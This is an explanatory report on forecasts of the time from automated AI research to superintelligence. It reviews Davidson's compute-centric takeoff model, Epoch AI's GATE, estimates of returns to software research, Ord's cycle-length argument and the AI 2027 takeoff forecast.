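No one can yet score a forecast of the gap, but many forecasts of AI progress can now be checked, and those for 2025 were fairly accurate. The Epoch AI post *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey whose median respondent expected AI to reach 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and it reached 40.7%. The largest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* acknowledges that the AI 2027 team overestimated progress on one coding test, predicting 85% by mid-2025 when the best score was 74.5%.

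Other forecasts were too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters underestimated how fast revenue would grow in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes earlier research in which experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on three established tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

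The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made similar errors. In late 2025, its median expert expected AI to solve 33% of the problems on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. The institute acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. In the April and May 2026 round, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before that round closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, which was close to the year-end forecast with more than seven months left.

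On balance, this record is some reason to expect automated AI research earlier than most respondents did, but it does not show that the gap will be shorter than they thought. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 expects automated research in 2036 and superintelligence in 2046. If both dates are five years too late, the correct dates are 2031 and 2041, and the gap is still ten years. If progress is twice as fast as she expects, the correct dates are 2031 and 2036, and the gap is five years. Automated research arrives in 2031 in both cases, so its early arrival would not show which error she had made.

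The scored forecasts also cover a period when people still directed the research, so they don't show how well forecasters can predict what happens once people are no longer needed. Forecasters with good short-term records may not be the best at long-term forecasts either. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI soon did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it much later.

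## How do economic models built on computing power predict the pace of automation?

Few survey respondents had worked out how AI would speed up research. Economists have long modelled how research produces growth and how machines take over work, and some researchers have combined those models with forecasts of computing power. The combined models mainly cover the period from AI that does some of the work to AI that does all of it. Most of that period comes before the gap between automated research and superintelligence.

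### Davidson's feedback loop

Later models build on the one in Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%.

In his fuller *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. Cognitive tasks include the mental parts of physical jobs, such as working out where a pipe is leaking. AI can "readily automate" a task if using AI would be profitable, organisations could adapt to it within a year, and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. Organisations don't need to have switched to AI already.

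What AI can do depends on the effective compute in the largest training run:

C = S × H × M

Here S is the efficiency of the software, H is how much computation a dollar buys, and M is the number of dollars spent on the run. The model then goes through the same loop again and again:

1. Each task has a threshold, and AI can do the task once C passes it. In Davidson's central case, AI can do 20% of tasks when C reaches 10³² operations and all of them at 10³⁶, assuming the algorithms of 2020.
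2. When AI does a share x of research tasks, research input rises by a factor of between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³.
3. More research improves software and hardware. Each doubling of all the research done so far brings about 1.25 doublings of S, or 5 doublings of H.
4. Higher S and H raise C, as does the extra money from a growing economy, and AI passes more thresholds.

The formula in the second step comes from the way people and AI share the work. If AI takes over half of the tasks, people can spend all their time on the other half and do twice as much of it. AI at least keeps up on its own half, so output doubles. AI can also do far more of its half than people did. Davidson guesses that this could raise output by up to another factor of 4, for a total of 8, before the human half limits further growth. He also includes inputs that neither people nor AI can replace, such as computing time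 for experiments, and these limit the speed-up further.

The pace of automation also depends on how much people invest. Davidson assumes that the world "wakes up" when AI can automate about 6% of tasks. After that, the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a ceiling.

### The effective compute gap

The effective compute gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task than to train AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times, which equals two jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

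His evidence is weak, as he acknowledges. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which gives a gap of about 100,000. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller number. People with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher on average, and by what he calls a heroic extrapolation, a brain ten times as large would gain about 120 points. If a model ten times as large needs 100 times the training, the gap is only about 100. But the gap could also exceed 100,000, because the first 20% of tasks might need training only on problems that take seconds, while the rest might need training on problems that take months.

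A wider compute gap slows the transition but can bring full automation sooner. Suppose full automation needs 10³⁶ operations whatever the size of the gap. With a gap of 10,000, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³² operations. With a gap of a million, it can do them at 10³⁰, which companies reach years earlier, so AI starts helping with research earlier.

### An example of crossing the gap

Suppose the gap is a factor of 10,000 in effective compute, and people alone raise effective compute tenfold every two years, so they would take eight years to cross it. Suppose also that each tenfold increase lets AI do another 20% of tasks, and that effective compute grows 1/(1 − x) times as fast when AI does a share x of them.

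| Share of tasks AI can do | Typical speed-up | Time for the next tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 1.4 | 1.4 years |
| 40% to 60% | 2 | 1 year |
| 60% to 80% | 3.3 | 0.6 years |
| 80% to 100% | 10 | 0.2 years |

The total is 3.2 years. If the gap is millionfold instead, crossing it takes 4.8 years, because each 20% of tasks needs more than a tenfold increase. If people alone would need four years for each tenfold increase, crossing the original gap takes 6.4 years.

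The last fifth of the tasks takes only ten weeks in this example, because AI is doing nearly all the research by then. But if a shortage of computing time for experiments capped the speed-up at 2, the whole transition would take about four and a half years.

Davidson's full model starts from a slower pace. People alone would need about 12 years to cross a 10,000-fold gap, and automation cuts this to about 5. He then ran 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs, and the median time fell to about 3 years. This was partly because he redrew the inputs in the many simulations that combined a wide gap with a low requirement for full automation, which would mean that AI could already do a noticeable share of the economy's work. Redrawing them lowered the median gap to about 2,000. Some simulations also made AI research easier to automate than other work, which further reduced the median time.

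| Years from 20% to 100% of tasks | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations, whole economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulations, software and hardware research | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Davidson's own view, whole economy | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Davidson's own view, software and hardware research | 1 | 5 | 25 |

The crossing takes longer for research tasks because it starts earlier, when AI is contributing less. By the time AI can automate 20% of the economy, it may already be able to automate 40% of research. Davidson's own estimates have a wider range than the simulation results because he allowed for sudden jumps in ability, which would shorten the crossing, and for delays in gathering data and deploying AI, which would lengthen it.

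### What GATE adds

Davidson had to guess when investment would surge and how fast it would grow. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) instead derives investment from its expected benefits. Each year, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other equipment to maximize the value people get from consumption over time. The planner also decides how to split computation between training AI and running it as "digital workers".

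GATE keeps Davidson's thresholds and compute gap. Each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks, from the point where new automation begins until it is complete. Running a model for longer can replace some training. For example, using 100 times as much computation per task may have the same effect as a training run ten times as large.

Software improves according to this equation:

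growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

I is yearly spending on software research, and θ is a constant that Epoch AI sets to match past progress. The exponent φ measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better, and λ measures how much extra spending helps. With Epoch AI's estimates of 0.32 for φ and 0.14 for λ, each doubling of software efficiency slows its growth by about 20%, and spending has to rise almost fivefold to offset the slowdown. Growth also slows as software approaches a maximum efficiency, which users can set anywhere from 50 to 100 million times the 2025 level.

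In GATE, adjustment costs rise very steeply with the speed at which the world's stock of AI chips expands. Epoch AI notes that a chip factory often takes about two years to build and start up. If the adjustment period is one year, expanding the stock at 10% a year costs 16% more than the list price of the chips, and expanding it at 100% a year costs 3.75 times the list price. The planner must also replace about 30% of the stock every year as chips fail or become obsolete.

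GATE produces curves over time for world output, consumption, investment, the largest training run and the share of tasks that AI can do. Users can change the inputs on a website and compare the results. Real companies would probably invest less in research than the model's planner does, because competitors share in the benefits. An optional setting therefore lowers research spending. Another makes the planner uncertain whether AI will ever be able to do every task.

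### How the predicted dates moved

According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model originally predicted full automation in 2040 with his preferred inputs, and the median of his simulations was 2043. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. By December 2025, the same model with newer data gave medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and GATE's median inputs gave 2034. A much simpler model by Kwa, which METR's *Notes* describe, predicted in February 2026 that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

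Forecasts with an earlier date for full automation usually also have a faster crossing from partial to full automation. When Davidson lowered the median requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to about 10³¹, the median date moved from 2043 to 2033 and the crossing shrank from 2.9 years to 1.7. A lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap between the compute needed for partial and full automation. The largest training run also still uses a small share of the world's chips when the crossing begins, so companies can quickly give it more.

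AI research may already have passed the 20% mark. At Anthropic, the share of research work that AI does with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. If the rise from 20% to 100% began in those months, Davidson's median of 4.3 years for research tasks would mean it ends in the second half of 2030. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic measured work completed at one company, while Davidson's percentages describe what AI could take over across all software and hardware research. Still, Anthropic's share rose much faster than the model's average pace.

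### After full automation

Neither model describes well what happens once AI can do every task. Davidson writes that this period was not his main focus. In GATE, additional computation after that point adds digital workers but doesn't make them more capable. Epoch AI notes that models of this kind often predict that growth levels off after full automation, and would like to test whether this holds when AI also speeds up research in fields other than AI. GATE also assumes that training is continuous rather than divided into separate runs, so it has no model generations to count.

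Davidson expects less than a year between AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional and AI that greatly surpasses people at virtually all of them. His starting point is probably later than the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), because he assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than other work. If so, his forecast of the gap would be somewhat longer when measured from the SAR.

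He reasons that people were already doubling software efficiency about once a year, and that fully capable AI would multiply the mental work on software research by more than ten. These AIs would also work without sleep and might think faster than people. He concludes that the first doubling would take a month or less, and that later doublings would more likely than not keep getting faster. Hardware progress would also be speeding up.

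This argument is much less detailed than his model of the approach, and it depends heavily on the yearly doubling. In the model, he cautiously assumes that software for training general AI doubles every two and a half years, so with a tenfold speed-up the first doubling would take three months. The argument also requires progress to speed up in proportion to the extra mental work. Davidson acknowledges that software improvements might be much harder to find by then, or that researchers might have to wait for expensive experiments and months-long training runs. He still expects superintelligence within a year, but he does not calculate how many doublings it would take.

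### Newer economic models

GATE leaves out AI automating research in the rest of the economy. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include it by modelling several fields of research in a feedback loop, where progress in one field helps the others. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips would make software experiments cheaper. The model also has an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

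Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which software research was fully automated but only 5% of the work in other sectors was. Growth became infinite within six years. As with Solomonoff's equations, the infinity can't be taken literally, but the model reaches any given level of technology before then. The result suggests that software research doesn't have to sustain an explosion alone if other fields contribute even a little. The simulation doesn't give a date for superintelligence because it measures growth, not what AI can do.

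All of these models may overestimate how much a huge number of AI researchers could achieve. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful pieces, work on them at the same time and combine the results. It still concludes that automated research would probably lead to an explosion.

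Effective compute also does not distinguish AI that is cheaper to run from AI that can do something new. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the two separately. If only efficiency improves, a company gets more and more work out of AI on the tasks it can already do, but people remain the bottleneck on the others. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of tasks, but the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour across all of them. Simpler models leave out this distinction because they treat researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform the researcher who led the development of the first GPT models.

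When the number of chips and people was held fixed, progress kept accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. In this model, the share of research tasks that only people can do approaches zero but never reaches it. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin before any AI met the definition of a SAR, and a forecast measured from the arrival of the SAR would miss the start of the explosion.

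## When does automated research speed itself up?

When AI takes over AI research, the amount of research a company can do jumps. Progress then keeps accelerating only if better software expands the AI workforce faster than new ideas get harder to find. Researchers usually assume a fixed number of chips when they study this, to see whether better software alone could sustain the acceleration.

### The first jump

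A company can run a huge number of copies of an AI researcher, because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Chan and colleagues estimate the number by counting tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of tests, models generated about 500,000 tokens in AI research runs of up to eight hours, or roughly a working day. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives about 20 million AI researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people that frontier companies employ.

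This estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes a less favourable case, in which the first automated researchers need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect the cost of matching an expert to fall soon afterwards. They estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and they roughly guess that full automation would cut the doubling time to a month or two.

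### How much work each doubling takes

Suppose a company with fully automated research doubles the efficiency of its software. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers. As in Yudkowsky's series, progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

Eth and Davidson summarise this with r, the number of times software output doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Software output is how much useful work AI can do on a fixed set of chips. Suppose people have done 1,000 researcher-years of work in a field by the time AI takes over.

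| r | Work for the next doubling, in researcher-years | Work for the one after | Time for the later doubling, compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 2 times as long |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | The same |
| 2 | 414 | 586 | 0.71 times as long |

When r is 2, another 1,000 researcher-years bring two doublings. When r is 0.5, total research has to quadruple for each doubling, so the first takes another 3,000 researcher-years and the second takes 12,000. The second takes only twice as long as the first because the AI workforce is twice as large by then.

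In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, and twice as many researchers do it. The time it takes, compared with the previous doubling, is therefore

b = 2^(1/r) / 2

This ratio is below 1 when r is above 1, so progress accelerates. (The formula for Yudkowsky's series used the letter r for the ratio that is b here.)

The formula assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. Economists often use a more general equation:

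dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. As in GATE's equation for software, one exponent (here β) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find, and another, λ, reflects how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate each other's work. After full automation, E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ is greater than β. In this version, r = λ/β and b = 2^(β−λ). Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which also passes 1 when λ passes β but generally has different values otherwise.

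### How months turn into years

If the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes b times as long as the one before, n doublings take

T × (1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b)

Five doublings take about 2.8T if b is 0.7 (r of about 2.1) and about 7.4T if b is 1.2 (r of about 0.8). The difference grows quickly with the number of doublings, as the next table shows for a first doubling of one month.

| r | b | 5 doublings (32 times the output) | 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) | 20 doublings (about a million times) |
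|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 10 months | 4.5 years | 91 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 7 months | 2 years | 14 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 months | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |

Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 saves about three months over five doublings and about 13 years over twenty, because each doubling takes b times as long as the one before. The twentieth doubling takes more than two years if r is 0.8 and about three days if r is 1.2.

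A forecast of the gap therefore depends on how many doublings separate a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) from superintelligence (ASI), which no one has measured. It also depends on T, because if the first doubling takes six months instead of one, every time in the table is six times as long.

Progress can be fast for a while even as it slows down. With r at 0.7, software output grows about thirtyfold in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson think this may be roughly how much the best AI systems now gain in a year from software, better chips and higher spending combined. The thirtyfold growth would happen when AI was already good enough to run its own research.

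### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. If efficiency doubled every 9 months while total research doubled every 12, r would be 12/9, or about 1.3. Eth and Davidson collected estimates that Epoch AI had made for several fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits | 1.1 |
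| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, judged by how much data it needs | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve a standard type of logic problem | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to frontier AI. The estimate of r for image recognition has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, and preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that r was at least as high for language models. Eth and Davidson's own best guess for AI software was 1 to 4.

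They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a period in which the number of chips is fixed, because in the past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year. Each increase in scale may also have made new algorithms useful for the first time, giving researchers more easy improvements to find. The outcome varies widely across the lower range. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take just over three months at 2 and 85 years at 0.5.

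Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest value is for language models, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 3.2. The ranges for the other two areas extend well below 1.

Chan and colleagues average λ and β across the three areas, getting 1.40 and 1.01, and calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of the recent pace. Progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. This calculation leaves out the first jump in research labour. If that jump cut the first doubling to one month, the same tenfold acceleration would take less than four months.

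The value of λ is surprisingly high. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, and Ord and Tadepalli both assume that λ is at most 1. Forecasts that agree on r can still differ on timing if they use different values of λ. With λ = 1 and the same r of about 1.4, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17.

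Chan and colleagues list several ways in which the estimates of r could be wrong. The estimates measure how much cheaper it has become to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running the models. Some improvements may also have depended on the growth in computing power over the same years, which would make r look higher than it would be with a fixed supply of chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r. The usual measure of research effort, the number of people who publish papers in a field, can be too high or too low depending on how the field is defined.

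Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, and both papers rely on similar historical data. The papers' agreement that r is probably above 1 is therefore weaker support than agreement between two independent studies would be.

### How many years of progress in one year

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden base a forecast on a wide range of values for r. They start from AI that could replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This is close to the older, stricter definition of a SAR.

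They ran many simulations with fixed chips, drawing three inputs at random:

- The first jump makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.
- The starting value of r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before it reaches its limits. As it gets closer to them, r falls and progress slows.

Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall pace, including the contribution of additional chips. They put this at roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute, so three years of progress is about a thousandfold increase.

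The assumed limits on software are one reason ten years of progress is so much less likely than three. If software can become only a million times as efficient, it can provide at most six years of progress, however high r is. Davidson and Houlden chose their range of limits partly by comparing AI training with the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime of learning. This comparison suggests much better learning algorithms are possible, but it doesn't show how much better than the brain an algorithm could be.

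They also tested two changes to the model. In one, AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. In the other, companies use some of their software gains to shorten training runs. The overall pattern held in both. The main uncertainty remains, since the ranges for all three inputs are partly guesses, and different ranges would give different probabilities.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

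The argument so far treats a better AI as equivalent to more copies of the same AI. This is exactly right for some improvements. When OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, it mostly made the same abilities cheaper. GPT-4, in contrast, had new abilities. To put both kinds of improvement on one scale, Eth and Davidson count a new ability as a doubling if it raises AI's total intellectual output as much as doubling the number of copies would.

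That conversion can overstate or understate the value of extra copies. Suppose progress depends on noticing that a widely used training method is flawed, and the company's AI isn't good enough to notice. Doubling the number of copies from one million to two million may not help at all, while a slightly more capable AI might see the flaw at once. But if the company already has a list of 10,000 promising experiments and needs someone to write the code, twice as many copies would be at least as useful as a cleverer model.

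An explosion in efficiency might not lead to superintelligence. A company could end up with a billion copies of a very good AI researcher, none much better than the best human at any single task. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". He regards models of it as a lower bound on what might happen, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was the better option. Companies can also turn some efficiency gains into new abilities. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a company can use the same chips to train a much more capable model.

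Tadepalli estimates a separate r for each kind of progress. AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year at tasks it could already do, while the research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first number by the logarithm of the second gives an r of 1.07 for efficiency, barely enough for progress to accelerate.

Capability is harder to measure, because no one has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to better software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only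 people could do before. He therefore estimates an r of 3.45 for capability, which would mean that the work only people can do shrinks more than fast enough to avoid holding back an explosion.

An explosion in this model requires both values to be above 1. In Tadepalli's simulations, the efficiency value was above 1 in 56% of cases and the capability value in 85%. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of cases. No simulation produced an explosion when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range, but 85% did when it was in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by about a factor of ten, so measuring it better would reduce the uncertainty more than measuring anything else in the model better.

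Once a SAR exists, work that only humans can do no longer slows research. Only the efficiency condition would then remain, and on Tadepalli's numbers the odds of meeting it are slightly better than even. But he warns that his model is unsuited to full automation. The model also treats AI that is better than any person at a task as just more efficient at it, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

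The time horizon is an imperfect measure of capability. Ord notes that it could become infinite if AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer tasks in METR's tests. That AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from experience.

### How long one cycle takes

In the equation for r, every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, a change can speed up further research only after someone has spent time developing it and putting it to use. If r is 2 and the first doubling of software output takes a month, the tenth takes little more than a day and the twentieth takes about an hour. A company would have to design, test and install all the improvements needed for the twentieth doubling within that hour.

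Ord therefore models the loop as a series of separate cycles and calls the length of each cycle its generation time. If every cycle takes at least a month, software cannot reach infinity by any fixed date, because only a finite number of cycles can happen before then. Growth can still be extremely fast. If the first monthly cycle brings one doubling, the second two and the third four, software output is 128 times as high after three months.

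Infinite growth in a finite time requires cycles to shrink quickly enough. If the first cycle takes 3 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, infinitely many cycles fit into 30 months. If the cycles take 3 months, then 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, even though the cycles become arbitrarily short.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies can shorten cycles indefinitely, and the time needed to train a new model is one likely obstacle. He describes a plausible scenario in which growth first speeds up as AI shortens the cycles, then continues at a high but steady percentage rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally slows as AI approaches some upper limit. That limit might be set by the design of neural networks or by a lack of training data, and it could be far below the highest possible intelligence.

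This is a strong objection to forecasts that take the infinity in the equations literally, but few do. Superintelligence requires a finite number of doublings, so a minimum cycle length affects the gap only if cycles become that short before superintelligence arrives. Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth will keep accelerating. An r above 1 this year is evidence that it will, but r could fall below 1 after a few more doublings.

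The gap could also be short without any further acceleration. If automation made progress ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, and superintelligence were five years of human-only progress beyond the first SAR, the gap would be six months.

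## How does AI 2027 get from automated coding to superintelligence in a year?

*Takeoff Forecast*, the best-known forecast of a fast takeoff, also divides the time the research would take humans by a speed-up from AI, but its speed-up keeps growing. Kokotajlo and Lifland published it in April 2025 as a companion to AI 2027, a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The forecast starts from a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027, and its median date for superintelligence (ASI) is about a year later, in April 2028. Automated AI research arrives partway through that year, so the gap between it and superintelligence is only the later part.

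### Two guesses for each step

For each step from one milestone to the next, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess how long people would need without AI and how much AI would speed them up (the uplift at each milestone). The first guess assumes that OpenBrain's researchers have just built the SC but aren't allowed to use it for research. It also assumes that the company hires nobody, adds no chips and can't train a system with more computation than the SC took.

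In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland illustrates the method with rough numbers. Work that would take humans alone three years takes three-fifths of a year at five times the speed. The human-only time already allows for ideas getting harder to find, so dividing it by the speedup avoids the mistake in the group's timelines model, which confused uplift with the pace of progress.

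| Step | Time people alone would need (80% range) | Uplift at the start and end | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 15% chance of no time; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

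The last column uses the median human-only times and leaves out the 15% chance. It assumes that uplift rises smoothly on a logarithmic scale as the research gets done, so halfway through the first step it is about 11, not 15. If people alone would need H years, and uplift rises from u₀ to u₁, the step takes

H × (1/u₀ − 1/u₁) / ln(u₁/u₀)

In the first step, the first year's worth of human work takes 2 months, the second 1.3, the third 0.9 and the fourth 0.6.

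All three steps would take people 118 years without AI. AI would cut that to almost 24 years if uplift stayed at 5, but uplift rises to 2,000, which cuts it to about ten months. The first step contains only 3% of the human work but takes nearly half of those ten months, leaving five and a half months between SAR and ASI.

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, uplift apparently rises with the amount of research done rather than with calendar time, although they write that it is interpolated exponentially "over time". Their published medians for the three steps are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years, or about 3.6, 3.6 and 1.9 months. The second and third match the table, whereas interpolating over calendar time would give 3.9, 2.3 and 1.4 months. The first median is a little shorter than in the table because of the 15% chance that the step takes no time.

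Those medians add up to nine months, yet the median date for ASI is 13 months after the SC. The difference arises because each step could take far longer than its median but only a little less. Suppose two steps each take 2, 4 or 12 months, with equal probability. Each has a median of 4 months, but the median total is 14 months, not 8, because at least one step takes 12 months in five of the nine possible combinations.

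### Where the human-only times come from

For the first step, Kokotajlo and Lifland list what the first SC might still lack.

| What the SC lacks | Probability | Time people alone would need |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because coding was the last skill missing | 15% | None |
| Research skills that cost no more computation to train than the SC did | 25% | 2 years |
| Research skills that cost much more computation to train | 30% | About 5 years |
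| Something that requires a scientific advance, such as learning from much less data | 30% | About 5 years |

In the second and third cases, developers would have to build new training exercises. For example, an AI might have to predict an experiment's result before the experiment is run, or pick the best research ideas of the past six months when its training data ends before that period.

The estimate for the second step depends on an assumption about diminishing returns: each doubling of all the research done so far improves AI researchers by the same proportion. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an AI as good as the company's median researcher would arrive after ten years' worth of research, and a SAR after five more. Total research grows from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. By definition, the SIAR is twice as far above the SAR as the SAR is above the median researcher, so total research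 has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more:

15 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 33.75

People would therefore need about 19 more years.

The third step uses the same method. ASI has to outclass the best people in each whole field, not just the best at one company. Kokotajlo and Lifland count this as slightly less than another jump of the same size. They add only about half a jump for extending the AI's ability from AI research to everything else, because they expect many of its skills to transfer. Their median estimate for the total is 1.5 jumps. Their central inputs give about 80 years for this step, and the median across their simulations is 95 years.

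Both of the later estimates depend heavily on the five years between the median researcher and the SAR, for which Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% range of 1 to 25 years. If the figure were ten years, total research would have to double twice more, from 20 years to 80, to reach the SIAR. People would need 60 years for the second step and about 560 for the third. With the same uplifts, the gap from SAR to ASI would grow from about 5 months to about 23.

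Kokotajlo and Lifland are also more optimistic than Davidson about the returns to research. They calculate that their guesses imply an r of about 4, compared with his estimate of 1.2. They argue that Davidson mostly measures how much less compute old abilities now require, which undervalues new ones. In their example, the world's best chess player could study for billions of years and still lose to the best programs. Tadepalli's later estimates of r are also much higher for capability than for efficiency.

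### Where the uplift figures come from

In the ten-day experiment described earlier, almost instant coding made research only 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland arrive at 5 for the SC because they expect a company to reorganise its research around fast coding. They guess at the effect of each change:

- Teams no longer stop for days to write code, so the company can give all its chips to its most valuable project for a while (1.5 to 3 times as fast).
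- Researchers design smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times).
- AI catches bugs before a run and stops failed runs early (1.2 to 2 times).
- Each experiment tests more things at once (1.1 to 1.5 times).
- Copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which slows research slightly (0.8 to 1 times).

The product is about 5.8, which AI 2027 reduces to 5. The same method gives an uplift of 417 for the SAR. AI 2027 rejects that number as intuitively too high and acknowledges that this is also a reason to think 5 is too high.

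They base the SAR's uplift of 25 on surveys instead. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work 60% as fast with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at leading companies uses more computing power, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Staff who think 30 times as fast have only a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought, so research would go 30 × 0.22, or about 7 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies this by 3, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by 2.5. Shared blind spots then cut the result by about half, to 26. A separate survey of five current and former employees of leading AI companies gave 24 after similar adjustments.

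The rise from 25 to 250 depends on research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends with experience at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which research taste accounted for 3.25. The SIAR is two such jumps above the SAR, which gives a factor of about 10 (3.25 squared). For ASI they multiply by another 8, less than the same rule would give, because they expect diminishing returns.

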